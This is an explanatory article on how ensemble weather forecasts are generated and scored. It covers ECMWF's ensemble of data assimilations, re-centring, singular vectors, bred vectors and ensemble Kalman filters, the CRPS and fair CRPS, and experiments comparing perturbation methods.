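# Ensemble weather forecasting with physics-based and machine-learning models: how the members are generated and what they cost

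## What an ensemble forecast is and how it is judged

An ensemble forecast is a set of weather forecasts, called members, that cover the same period but differ slightly in how they start or run. The range of their results shows how uncertain the weather is. One member, the control, starts from the best available estimate of the present weather, and the rest start from slightly altered versions of it. If 15 of 50 members predict more than 25 mm of rain in a town on a given day, a forecaster can put the chance of such rain at about 30%.

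Thirteen global centres contribute ensemble forecasts to a shared archive, according to *TIGGE at 20* (2026), and no two of them represent uncertainty in exactly the same way. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, hosts the archive in Europe. Its main ensemble, IFS ENS, has a control and 50 perturbed members, which start twice a day and run 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026). ECMWF runs a second ensemble, AIFS ENS, in which a neural network replaces the equations of the atmosphere.

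### How a single forecast comes about

A physics-based model steps the equations of the atmosphere forward in time on a grid. It divides the air into boxes and stores the wind, temperature, humidity and so on for each. From the equations it computes how fast each value is changing, moves every value forward by a short interval (the time step), and repeats. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, gives the simplest version of the procedure:

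$$X_{n+1} = X_n + F(X_n)\,\Delta t$$

Here $X_n$ is the whole state after $n$ steps, $F$ is the rate of change and $\Delta t$ is the time step. ECMWF's model has grid boxes about 9 km wide in 137 layers, and its full state is on the order of a billion numbers. The model treats the air within a box as uniform, so it cannot directly represent a thundercloud a few kilometres across. It estimates the effect of each process too small for the grid with a parametrisation, a simplified formula that uses the box's average values. ECMWF has parametrisations for convection, large-scale cloud, radiation, exchanges with the surface, turbulent mixing and the drag of waves that form over mountains.

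The model also needs a state to start from, and observations alone cannot supply a billion numbers. Data assimilation combines them with a short earlier forecast, the background. The result, called the analysis, is the background plus a correction $\delta x$, and one standard method picks the correction that minimises

$$J(\delta x) = \tfrac12\,\delta x^{T}B^{-1}\delta x + \tfrac12\,(H\delta x - d)^{T}R^{-1}(H\delta x - d)$$

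The first term grows as the analysis moves away from the background, and the second grows as it moves away from the observations. $d$ is the difference between the observations and the values the background implies for them, and $H$ converts model variables into the quantities that instruments measure. $B$ and $R$ describe the expected errors of the background and the observations, so whichever has the smaller expected error gets more weight. The analysis is a good estimate but never exact, and forecast model errors enter it through the background.

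Weather centres can run the same procedure over past decades with one fixed system, which gives a consistent record called a reanalysis. Most learned models are trained on ERA5, the reanalysis ECMWF released in 2019.

A learned model is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers (parameters), which its developers train on past weather to predict the next state from the current one. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five well-known designs under the same conditions: GraphCast, AIFS, Aurora, Pangu and SFNO. The published versions have between 37 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The training data were about 61,000 ERA5 states from 1979 to 2020, six hours apart, on a grid of 0.25 degrees (about 28 km at the equator). The network estimates the state six hours after the one it receives, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce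 the error. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds the network its own output, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The network solves no equations of motion, but it still depends on a physics-based model because, as Palmer (2024) points out in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, both the training data and the starting states come from assimilating observations into such a model.

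### Why small errors grow

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied a system of three equations for convection in a layer of fluid. He found that every solution was unstable, meaning that two runs with slightly different starting values ended up far apart. He illustrated this with a simpler sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, in which each step doubles the current value $M$ if it is below one half and replaces it with $2-2M$ if it is above. Two sequences that start a distance $\varepsilon$ apart are $2^k\varepsilon$ apart after $k$ steps, as long as the difference stays small. An initial error of one millionth therefore grows as large as the whole range after about 20 steps. Lorenz concluded that precise forecasts of the sufficiently distant future are impossible unless the present is known exactly, but he could not say whether "sufficiently distant" meant a few days or a few centuries.

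Errors in the 1963 system grow exponentially, but a small enough initial error still allows a forecast as far ahead as desired. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is not true of the atmosphere. Palmer, a physicist who had a leading role in building ECMWF's ensemble, explains the argument this way. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double roughly every three days, errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies below the clouds faster still. Suppose a model gives useful forecasts for 7 days, and a bigger computer allows grid boxes half the size. If errors at the newly resolved scale double twice as fast, the smaller boxes add only 3.5 days. Halving them again adds 1.75 days, and the total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, never exceeds 14 days.

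Lorenz's idea of a finite limit to predictability has held up better than the model he derived it from. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the model is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while stressing results for a turbulent flow with a different energy spectrum. Palmer writes that it was still unknown at the time whether the limit is a rigorous property of the equations of fluid motion.

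More important for ensembles, small errors do not grow at a constant rate. The equations are nonlinear, so the rate depends on the state in which the error occurs. Palmer shows this with a ring of nearby starting points in Lorenz's 1963 system. From one part of the system the ring does not widen at all, and from another it spreads until it is impossible to predict which of two regimes will follow. The atmosphere also has days when small errors grow little and days when they grow explosively. A single forecast gives one value for each place and time on either kind of day, so it cannot show how much a slightly different start would have changed the result, and therefore how uncertain it is.

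### From one forecast to a sample of forecasts

The direct remedy is to forecast the probability distribution itself. Edward Epstein proposed this in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969), which treats the laws of the atmosphere as deterministic and the initial state as a probability distribution, and solves for how that distribution evolves. In a small set of equations, the method gave much smaller mean squared errors than a single forecast and also described the uncertainty, but it needed far more computation. It tracked the means, variances and covariances of the model variables, and the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of variables. A state of a billion numbers has about 5 × 10¹⁷ covariances. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, calls solving directly for the probability "completely impracticable".

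To make an ensemble, a forecasting centre draws a limited number of starting states, runs the ordinary model from each, and treats the results as a sample from the forecast distribution, which it cannot compute directly. Du and colleagues (1997) describe this as a finite approximation to Epstein's method and credit Leith (1974) with an early demonstration that it beats a single run. Part of the gain comes from averaging. Suppose the observed weather behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the members, with variance $\sigma^2$. The squared error of any one member then averages $2\sigma^2$, while the squared error of the mean of $M$ members averages $\sigma^2(1+1/M)$, which is about half as much for a large ensemble. But averaging also smooths away the extremes, which users most need to know about, so the distribution matters more than the mean.

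The first real-time ensemble system that Palmer knows of began at the UK Met Office in November 1985. It produced monthly outlooks from seven runs, started from successive analyses 12 hours apart. Extending the idea to forecasts a few days ahead met resistance because forecasters thought of that range as deterministic, and many preferred to use the computer time to improve the single forecast. Others tried to predict how large the error of the single forecast would be. Palmer objects to this with the example of the October 1987 storm, which struck southern England with hurricane-force gusts after a forecast of a fairly benign day. An ensemble with a few stormy members would have shown that a storm was possible, whereas a prediction of large error would only have shown that the forecast was probably poor.

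ECMWF completed its first operational ensemble run on 24 November 1992. The ensemble had 33 members on a grid of about 210 km and ran three times a week, forecasting ten days ahead. On 7 December, the US National Meteorological Center began daily ensembles of 14 forecasts. It had no spare computer time, so it had to reduce resolution. Tracton and Kalnay (1993), in *Operational Ensemble Prediction at the National Meteorological Center*, report a test of 39 ten-day forecasts in which the grid spacing increased from 105 km to 210 km after day 5, making the model run about nine times faster from then on. Skill for the average over days 6 to 10 was virtually unchanged. Averaging the members helped less than theory predicts, since the plain 14-member mean did about as well as the latest single forecast. Tracton and Kalnay expected the larger gain to come from the information on uncertainty.

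### Initial uncertainty and model uncertainty

Ensemble members can differ because of two kinds of uncertainty. Initial uncertainty is about the state of the atmosphere when the forecast starts, and ensembles represent it by perturbing the analysis, which is the estimate of that state. ECMWF combines two methods to do this. Model uncertainty comes from errors in the forecast model, mainly in the parametrisations, which replace processes with rough formulas. Ensembles represent it by adding randomness to the physics during the run.

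ECMWF's first ensemble represented only uncertainty in the initial conditions, because when two centres' forecasts disagreed, the cause was usually a difference in their analyses and not in their models. But according to Palmer, the members were somewhat too close together by day 7 outside the tropics, and far too close by day 3 in the tropics. Larger initial perturbations could have corrected the spread at day 7, but would have made the members too far apart in the first days. ECMWF added a scheme for model uncertainty in 1998.

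Some of an ensemble's initial uncertainty is model error from a few hours earlier, because model error feeds into the analysis through the background. Palmer suspects that in regions of active thunderstorms this may be the dominant part of the initial uncertainty.

### Spread and reliability

Spread is the standard deviation of the members around their mean. A smaller spread suggests a more predictable situation, but only if the ensemble is reliable, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. When a reliable ensemble gives a 30% chance of rain, for example, it rains about 30% of the time. Checking reliability requires many forecasts.

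Reliability alone is easy to achieve. A forecast that gives the long-term average frequency of rain every day is reliable but nearly useless. The usual aim, as Roberts (2026) puts it in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, is to make the distribution as sharp (narrow) as possible while keeping it reliable.

The commonest test compares the spread with the error of the ensemble mean. Under the same assumption as before, that the observation $y$ is like one more member, the squared error of the mean $\bar{x}$ averages $\sigma^2(M+1)/M$. The average squared distance of the members from their own mean is slightly smaller, $\sigma^2(M-1)/M$, because the mean sits in the middle of those particular members. Correcting for this gives the spread-error ratio:

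$$\text{SER} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M-1}}\;\sqrt{\frac{\left\langle \frac1M\sum_{m}(x_m-\bar{x})^2\right\rangle}{\left\langle (y-\bar{x})^2\right\rangle}}$$

The angle brackets denote averages over many forecasts. A reliable ensemble should have a ratio of 1. Below 1 the ensemble is under-dispersive, with too little spread for its error, and above 1 it is over-dispersive. Palmer reproduces a comparison for 2016 in which ECMWF's spread and error matched closely for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface over the northern hemisphere, while the US and UK ensembles were under-dispersive.

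Roberts notes that an ensemble can be too wide in some weather situations and too narrow in others and still have an average ratio of 1. A large spread also does not mean that today's forecast will be bad. Tracton and Kalnay report that the correlation between spread and the skill of individual forecasts is generally rather small, since any one forecast can turn out well by chance.

### The continuous ranked probability score

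To rank ensembles, forecasters want one number that takes account of both accuracy and spread. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $x$, the score is the squared gap between $F$ and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observation, added up over all values:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\right)^2dx$$

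The score is strictly proper, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the forecast distribution equals the true one. A forecaster cannot gain on average by issuing probabilities other than the true ones. For an ensemble of $M$ members the same quantity has a simpler form:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}|x_m-y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}|x_m-x_l|$$

The first term is the average distance from the members to the observation. The second is half the average distance between members, and it reduces the score. With a single member, the second term is zero, so the score is the absolute error, in the same units as the forecast.

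If three members forecast 10, 12 and 14 degrees and the observation is 13, their distances to the observation are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.67. The distances between members, counting each pair in both orders, add up to 16, and 16 divided by 2 × 3² is 0.89. The score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 degrees. The integral gives the same result apart from rounding, adding 0.22 from the stretch between 10 and 12 degrees, 0.44 from 12 to 13, and 0.11 from 13 to 14.

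The fair CRPS changes only the divisor of the second term:

$$\text{fair CRPS} = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}|x_m-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}|x_m-x_l|$$

Now the credit is 16 divided by 2 × 3 × 2, or 1.33, and the score is 0.33. The two scores differ for the same forecast because three of the nine pairs in the double sum match a member with itself, at distance zero. The ordinary score includes these pairs in its average and so understates how far apart two independent draws from the distribution would be. The fair score averages over only the six pairs of different members. It estimates the score that an unlimited number of members from the same distribution would get, whereas the ordinary score measures the three members as if they were the entire forecast.

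As a result, the ordinary score penalises small ensembles for being small, and a forecaster with few members can improve it by making them closer together than the real uncertainty warrants. Roberts describes this as rewarding overconfident forecasts. The two versions of the spread term differ by only 2% with 50 members, but by a third with three, as here.

The fair score has weaknesses. If all members but one equal the observation, the value of the remaining member does not affect the score, as *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) notes. Members at 13, 13 and 40 degrees, with 13 observed, get a perfect fair score of 0, while the ordinary score is 3. This is a minor problem in evaluation but a more serious one when developers train a network on the score. The fair score also assumes that the members are independent draws. Roberts shows that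 a correction that adjusts each member using the ensemble mean can lower the fair score of an already reliable ensemble while making the ensemble over-dispersive.

Published comparisons use both versions. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a learned ensemble model, reports the ordinary one because its members start from a limited set of analyses made for a physics-based ensemble, and a larger ensemble would have to reuse them. Many comparisons also convert the CRPS into a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than the long-term average. ECMWF tracks how many days ahead its ensemble's skill score for temperature at 850 hPa stays above 25%, and that range has grown by about a day and a half per decade.

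## How the starting states are perturbed

ECMWF starts its 50 perturbed members from states that should differ from the analysis by about as much as the analysis differs from the real atmosphere. It builds them from two kinds of perturbation. The Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA), a set of 50 analyses made with perturbed inputs, samples the errors that have built up so far. Singular vectors, the patterns of initial error that grow most over a fixed time, add errors that are likely to matter later in the forecast. In Cycle 50r1, the version of the forecasting system that ECMWF introduced on 12 May 2026, member $k$ starts from

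$$x_k = x_{\text{EDA},k} + F\left(x_c - \overline{x}_{\text{EDA}}\right) + p_k$$

Here $x_{\text{EDA},k}$ is the $k$-th state from the EDA, $\overline{x}_{\text{EDA}}$ is the mean of all 50, and $x_c$ is the unperturbed analysis, from which the control starts. The filter $F$ keeps only large-scale features, and $p_k$ is a random combination of singular vectors.

### Fifty analyses with perturbed inputs

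ECMWF's assimilation method, 4D-Var, minimises the function $J$ from the previous section over a 12-hour window, and compares each observation with the model's state at the time of the measurement. For the EDA, ECMWF runs 4D-Var 50 times with perturbed inputs and once without. The ECMWF user guide page *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)* lists the perturbations. Each observation gets a normally distributed random error, with the variance that the assimilation assumes for that observation type. Sea-surface temperature, sea ice and soil moisture get random errors too. The forecast model runs with SPP, a scheme that varies uncertain quantities inside the parametrisations.

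Each of the 50 runs uses its own analysis to start a short forecast, which becomes the background for its next analysis. In the first cycle the runs differ only in their inputs, and from the second on they also differ in their backgrounds. New observations bring the runs closer together, and the forecasts between analyses let them drift apart. The spread is therefore larger where observations are few or inaccurate.

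An example with one temperature shows why this gives the right amount of spread. Suppose the background and a thermometer reading have independent errors, each typically 1 degree. The best analysis is the average of the two, and its error is typically 0.71 degrees. If we add random errors of the same size to the background and the reading and repeat the analysis many times, the added errors are averaged in the same way as the real ones, so the analyses also scatter by 0.71 degrees.

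But this works only if the assumed errors are right. If the assimilation assumes an error of 0.7 degrees for a thermometer whose real error is 1 degree, it gives the reading too much weight and perturbs it too little. The analyses then scatter by 0.57 degrees, although their actual error is 0.75 degrees.

The EDA began in 2010 with 10 perturbed analyses and grew to 25 in 2013 and 50 in 2019. With 25 analyses, each perturbation was used for two forecast members, added in one and subtracted in the other. Lang, Hólm and colleagues showed in *A 50-member Ensemble of Data Assimilations* that paired members differed from each other by distinctly more than members of different pairs did. This violates the fair CRPS's assumption that members are independent draws. With 50 analyses, each member has its own perturbation.

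Since late 2024 the 50 perturbed runs have also shared some information, using a procedure described in *Soft re-centring Ensemble of Data Assimilations* by Hólm, Bonavita and Lang. The unperturbed run first completes a round of minimisation. ECMWF then shifts all 50 backgrounds so that their mean matches the unperturbed background, and adds the correction found by the unperturbed run. The perturbed runs start their own minimisation from there, so each needs less computation, without loss of accuracy. The shift is the same for all 50, so it does not reduce the differences between them.

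### Re-centring on the unperturbed analysis

The EDA's latest analyses are not ready in time to start the ensemble, because ECMWF delays the EDA until enough computer time is free. An ensemble that starts at 00 UTC therefore uses six-hour forecasts started from the EDA analyses for 18 UTC the evening before. Buizza (2010), in *Combined use of EDA- and SV-based perturbations in the EPS*, found that the ensemble was as skilful with perturbations taken from six-hour forecasts as with perturbations taken from the analyses.

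These states are less accurate than the unperturbed analysis. They lack the latest six hours of observations, and the runs behind them use a cheaper configuration. ECMWF corrects for this by re-centring, which shifts all 50 states so that their mean moves to the unperturbed analysis $x_c$. The same analysis starts version 2 of AIFS ENS, according to ECMWF (2026). Until Cycle 50r1, the shift covered every scale of motion:

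$$x_k = x_{\text{EDA},k} + \left(x_c - \overline{x}_{\text{EDA}}\right)$$

Re-centring improves the forecast only because $x_c$ is much better than the EDA's analyses. Lang, Bonavita and Leutbecher (2015), in *On the impact of re‐centring initial conditions for ensemble forecasts*, tested re-centring by itself by using the EDA's own unperturbed analysis as the centre, which lacks that advantage. The resulting forecasts were worse than those started directly from the perturbed EDA analyses. Re-centring also made successive forecasts less consistent and changed how often rain fell in the first 12 hours.

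The harm comes from small features that the observations do not pin down. Suppose a tropical cyclone could be at any of five places along a line, with its central pressure 40 hPa below the surroundings. The 50 EDA states put it at each place equally often, so their mean has a shallow low of 8 hPa everywhere. The unperturbed analysis puts the cyclone at place 3, and one EDA state puts it at place 1. Re-centring that state gives the following pressure deficits, in hPa:

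| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA state | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus the unperturbed analysis | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the EDA mean | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Starting state | 32 | −8 | 32 | −8 | −8 |

The member starts with two cyclones and with pressure that is too high around them, although every state used to create it had only one cyclone.

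This happened with Tropical Cyclone Freddy, which crossed the Indian Ocean in February 2023. Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, in *Improving mesoscale aspects in the ensemble forecast initial conditions*, built the ensemble for 17 February with full re-centring. Member 36's cyclone had two centres, others were stretched or hook-shaped, and about a third of the 50 were badly distorted. These shapes were absent from the unperturbed analysis and the EDA states, and they vanished within 24 hours of the forecast's start. The problem became more noticeable in 2024, when ECMWF refined the EDA's grid from 18 to 9 km and its small-scale features became stronger.

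The same effect appears in the variance of the wind. If the analysis and an EDA state have unrelated small-scale features, each of variance $V$, the starting state combines both and has a variance of nearly $2V$. Leutbecher and colleagues found up to 75% more variance at the start than later in the forecast, at all scales smaller than about 800 km.

In Cycle 50r1 the filter $F$ limits the shift towards the newer analysis to large scales. The model can represent its upper-air fields as sums of waves on the sphere, and a wave's total wavenumber is roughly the number of its wavelengths that fit around the globe. The filter keeps waves up to total wavenumber 159, those with wavelengths of about 250 km or more, and removes shorter ones. Each member's small scales therefore come from one EDA state alone.

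A cutoff below about 100 removes too much of the newer information from the members and lowers forecast skill, while one above about 250 leaves distorted cyclones. With a cutoff of 159, none of the 50 members for Freddy had a major deformation. Skill barely changed in tests with ten perturbed members for June to August 2022, where the fair CRPS for the height of the 500 hPa surface improved by less than 0.5%, and only early in the forecast. The benefit is a more realistic first day of the forecast. Some excess variance remains at wavenumbers between 50 and 160.

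### Finding the errors that grow fastest

Re-centred EDA states alone give an ensemble whose members stay too close together. ECMWF makes up the difference with singular vectors. The idea is easiest to see with two variables. Suppose the error in these variables changes over one period according to the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvalues here are 1 and 0.5, so an error along the first eigenvector keeps its size and an error along the second shrinks by half. Some errors that combine the two directions can still grow if the eigenvectors are not perpendicular.

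To find the largest growth, consider the squared length of the error after one period, $(Mx)^T(Mx) = x^T M^T M x$. For starting errors of length 1, it is largest along the leading eigenvector of

$$M^T M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 9.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose eigenvalues are 10.23 and 0.024. Their square roots, 3.20 and 0.16, are the singular values, and the eigenvectors are the singular vectors. The leading one is (0.31, 0.95). $M$ turns it into (3.16, 0.48), which is 3.2 times as long and points in quite a different direction.

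The growth is possible because the eigenvectors of $M$, (1, 0) and (−6, 1), point in almost opposite directions. The starting error is 6.02 times the first plus 0.95 times the second, two large parts that nearly cancel. After one period the second part has halved but the first has not, so they no longer cancel and the error is large. The growth is temporary, and no error ever becomes more than 6.1 times its starting size, however often $M$ acts. Temporary growth can still matter a great deal because a forecast covers a limited time.

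### Singular vectors of the atmosphere

For the atmosphere, $M$ describes how a small error in the starting state develops over 48 hours. The model itself is nonlinear, but small errors evolve almost linearly for a day or two. Leutbecher and Palmer (2007), in *Ensemble Forecasting*, explain how to calculate their growth. Take a forecast as the reference and write the model as $dx/dt = F(x)$, where $F$ now stands for the model's rate of change, as in the previous section, and not for the filter. A small error $\delta$ then obeys

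$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = A(t)\,\delta$$

where $A(t)$ contains the derivatives of $F$ along the reference forecast. A program that solves this equation is a tangent-linear model. Its adjoint, the program for the transpose of the same matrix, runs backwards from the end of the period to the beginning. 4D-Var needs both programs too, so ECMWF already has them. The reference forecast starts from a 6-hour forecast, not from the new analysis. This lets ECMWF compute singular vectors before the analysis is finished, and Leutbecher and Palmer report no loss of skill.

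The calculation also needs a measure of size that can add errors in wind, temperature and pressure together. ECMWF uses total energy. For errors $u$ and $v$ in the wind, $T$ in temperature and $p_s$ in surface pressure, the squared size is

$$\|x\|^2 = \frac12\int\!\!\int\left(u^2+v^2+\frac{c_p}{T_r}T^2\right)dp\,ds + \frac12 R_dT_rp_r\int(\ln p_s)^2\,ds$$

The integrals cover the whole atmosphere and the Earth's surface. $c_p$ and $R_d$ are the heat capacity and gas constant of dry air, and $T_r$ and $p_r$ are a reference temperature and pressure. With $T_r = 300$ K, a temperature error of 1 K counts as much as a wind error of 1.8 m/s.

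The leading singular vector is the starting error with the largest ratio of final to initial size. The next is the one with the largest ratio among errors at right angles to it, and so on. According to ECMWF's *Part V* (2026), the ensemble volume of its model documentation, they are the solutions of

$$M^{*}E M x = \lambda D x$$

where $D$ and $E$ are the measures of size at the start and at the end, $M^{*}$ is the adjoint and $\lambda$ is the square of the growth factor. This is the two-variable calculation again, except that the matrix has several hundred thousand rows even on the coarse grid that ECMWF uses here, and nobody can write it out.

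The Lanczos method finds the leading solutions without building the full matrix. It starts from a random error, runs it forward 48 hours with the tangent-linear model, and runs the result back with the adjoint. Each round strengthens the fast-growing part of the error. In the two-variable example, one round turns the poor starting guess (1, 0) into (1, 3). A second gives (10, 30.75), whose direction matches the leading singular vector to three digits. Lanczos keeps the result of every round, makes each new one perpendicular to the earlier ones, and uses them to build a small matrix whose largest eigenvalues approximate those of the full matrix. ECMWF's default settings allow 70 rounds to find 50 singular vectors.

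ECMWF computes 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere poleward of 30 degrees, because a single global calculation would put most of them in the winter hemisphere, where errors grow faster. In the 2007 ensemble, skill improved as the number of vectors rose to about 50 and then levelled off. The 48-hour period is short enough for the linear approximation to hold and long enough for the vectors to keep growing well into the forecast. Adding condensation to the linear model and shortening the period to 24 hours improved forecasts of some intense storms but slightly reduced skill overall.

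In the tropics, perturbation growth depends on condensation and convection, which the linear model used for higher latitudes leaves out. When researchers added these processes and optimised for the whole tropics, the linear model greatly exaggerated the growth. ECMWF therefore computes tropical singular vectors only around tropical cyclones, five for each target region. It keeps these perpendicular to the hemisphere's 50 vectors so that a storm moving poleward does not get the same perturbation twice.

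ECMWF's documentation is inconsistent on two settings for the singular vectors. The chapter on method gives 137 vertical levels and up to 6 tropical regions, while the chapter on computation gives 91 levels and up to 12 regions. The 91-level figure carries a note dated April 2014, when the ensemble still had 91 levels, so 137 is probably current. The computation chapter also describes a rule that merges regions when there are more than six, which suggests that six is the working limit and that the software has room for 12.

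### From singular vectors to perturbations

Each member gets a random mixture of the vectors. For every set of vectors (one per hemisphere and one per tropical region), ECMWF draws a random coefficient $\alpha_j$ for each vector $v_j$ and adds up the products:

$$p_k = \sum_{\text{sets}}\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The coefficients come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\beta$. ECMWF limits them to within three standard deviations of the mean, because a very large perturbation could make the model numerically unstable.

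The size of the perturbations depends on $\beta = \gamma/\kappa$. To get $\kappa$, ECMWF measures the singular vectors in units of the analysis error that the EDA estimates for that day, and averages over the set. When the EDA estimates a larger error, $\kappa$ falls and the perturbations grow. ECMWF chose the present value of $\gamma$, 0.0175, by trial to give the ensemble an adequate spread.

### Bred vectors and the ensemble Kalman filter

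Other centres have perturbed their starting states without singular vectors. Toth and Kalnay developed bred vectors for the US ensemble that began in December 1992. To make one, a centre adds a random perturbation to an analysis and runs the full model from the perturbed and unperturbed states for 6 to 24 hours. It scales the difference between the two forecasts down to the size of a typical analysis error, adds it to the next analysis, and repeats the process. After several rounds the random start no longer matters, and the difference is a pattern that has been growing over the preceding days. The method needs no tangent-linear or adjoint model.

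Bred vectors reflect past growth, so they may grow more slowly in the forecast than singular vectors, which are chosen for their future growth. With the matrix above, a perturbation that starts as the leading singular vector grows by a factor of 3.2 in the first round of breeding, 1.44 in the second and 1.15 in the third. Over further rounds it approaches the direction (1, 0), which does not grow. The real atmosphere changes from day to day, so bred vectors there keep growing, but generally not as fast as possible.

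The scaling step is only a rough substitute for data assimilation, because it shrinks all errors by the same factor, whereas observations reduce large-scale errors more than small-scale ones. The US centre replaced breeding with a related method in May 2006.

An ensemble Kalman filter assimilates observations, using a set of short forecasts to estimate the background errors. It does this by calculating how the errors at different places vary together across the set. It then combines the forecasts with the observations to produce a new set of analyses, from which the next forecasts start. Some versions perturb the observations, as the EDA does, but the University of Reading's *A Square-Root Ensemble Kalman Filter Demonstration with the Lorenz model* describes one that adjusts the members by formula instead.

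The main weakness is the small number of members. With 50, the estimated correlation between two unrelated places is typically about 0.14 in size, so an observation in France would slightly alter the analysis over Australia. Most filters suppress such long-range correlations, a step called localisation. The UK Met Office's 2007 ensemble used a filter that needs especially little computation but does not allow localisation, so it could supply perturbations but not the analysis.

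Unlike singular vectors, the EDA and the ensemble Kalman filter are designed to sample the errors the analysis is likely to have.

### The case for choosing fast-growing errors

ECMWF's reasoning has four premises:

1. Analysis errors can point in an enormous number of directions, and an ensemble has only a few dozen members.
2. Only a small share of these directions grow quickly, and they account for most of the large forecast errors.
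3. A small random sample may largely miss them, and the ensemble will then have little spread on a day when the forecast goes badly wrong.
4. This kind of false confidence damages the credibility of an ensemble, so a centre should take special care to avoid it.

It follows that the perturbations should lie in the fast-growing directions.

There is good evidence that only a small share of the possible directions matter for error growth. Leutbecher and Palmer cite a model of the global circulation with 1,449 variables, in which small errors grow in the long run along only about 100 directions. Other researchers traced two-day forecast errors back to the starting state and found that the errors were most sensitive to changes largely along the leading singular vectors. When they adjusted the starting state accordingly, some very bad forecasts improved greatly.

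The premise about random samples is weaker. Fifty independent draws from the right distribution estimate the standard deviation of any one normally distributed quantity, such as the temperature in Paris on day 5, to within about 10%, however many variables the model has. They would therefore rarely give a very small spread when the true uncertainty was large.

ECMWF doubts that this condition holds. The distribution of analysis errors is not well known, so a truly random sample is hard to define. ECMWF cites a case in which singular vectors captured a major change of weather regime and random perturbations did not. It also cites a study with a simplified model, in which a small spread among members started from singular vectors reliably indicated that a large random ensemble had a small spread too. This study supports the premise about false confidence more directly, because it had a large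 random ensemble for comparison.

The main objection to singular vectors is that they do not sample analysis error fairly. In a reliable ensemble, the real atmosphere behaves like one more member. But singular vectors give every member errors chosen for their growth, and the real analysis error need not be of that kind. Total energy is also a crude guide to which errors are likely, since it treats a 1-degree error as equally likely over a densely observed continent and a sparsely observed ocean. ECMWF has tried singular vectors based on the assimilation's error estimates, but they did not improve the forecasts.

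In *Singular vector ensemble forecasting systems and the prediction of flow dependent uncertainty*, Jewson, Ambaum and Ziehmann report that correcting the average spread and its day-to-day variation separately, which a single scaling factor cannot do, improved forecasts from ECMWF's ensemble. Using a simple linear model, they suggest that all ensembles built on singular vectors may need separate corrections.

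Experiments with simplified models mostly favour fair sampling. In Lorenz's three-variable system, random perturbations gave more skilful ensembles than singular or bred vectors. In several studies with larger models, perturbed observations or ensemble Kalman filters performed better. However, one study showed little difference between methods, and in another the advantage was largest early in the forecast and marginal by about day 5.

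Buizza, Leutbecher and Isaksen (2007), in *Potential Use of an Ensemble of Analyses in the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction*, reply that such studies use artificial observations and assume a perfect or nearly perfect model. The reply has force because those assumptions make the error distribution known, whereas real forecasters do not know it. But it does not show that singular vectors resemble analysis errors. It defends using them to supply spread that better-founded methods fail to produce. Lang makes this case in *Combining EDA and SVs to initialise Ensemble forecasts*, arguing that their use is justified as long as the ensemble lacks spread in their directions.

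### What happened when ECMWF compared them

Buizza and his colleagues ran four versions of the ensemble on 20 dates in September and October 2006, each with the same model and 50 perturbed members. The first used only the EDA, and the second used only singular vectors for the coming 48 hours. The third, the operational version at the time, combined those singular vectors with evolved ones, which ECMWF had computed two days earlier and carried forward to the start of the forecast to represent past error growth. The fourth combined the EDA with the singular vectors for the coming 48 hours. The table compares the spread of temperature at 850 hPa with the error of the ensemble mean.

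| Source of perturbations | Northern hemisphere outside the tropics, after day 2 | Tropics |
|---|---|---|
| EDA only | about 50% too small | about 25% too small |
| Singular vectors only | close to the error | about 50% too small |
| Singular vectors and evolved singular vectors | close to the error | about 50% too small |
| EDA and singular vectors | close to the error | about 25% too small |

Skill followed the same pattern. The EDA alone was significantly worse than singular vectors alone outside the tropics and significantly better in the tropics. Combining the two matched the operational ensemble in the north and beat it in the tropics.

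Singular vectors did poorly in the tropics because they covered only the areas around cyclones. Outside the tropics, the EDA perturbations started too small and grew too slowly. They tilted less with height than singular vectors, whose tilt lets them draw energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. After five days, the EDA perturbations had produced about half as much spread as the singular vectors.

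The experiment had only 10 perturbed EDA analyses, so five members shared each one. That would reduce the initial spread by only about 5%, far too little to explain the shortfall. But the experiment covered only 20 dates in one autumn, and the 2006 EDA was much coarser than today's.

Buizza reports a larger test of 88 forecasts from October to December 2009, in which EDA perturbations replaced the evolved singular vectors and the remaining singular vectors were made 10% smaller. Outside the tropics, the new ensemble removed about half of the shortfall in spread during the first 48 hours. The gain in CRPS skill was small but statistically significant up to day 6 in the northern hemisphere and day 10 in the southern. In the tropics it was larger and lasted until day 9. This test led ECMWF to adopt the combination in June 2010, which it still uses.

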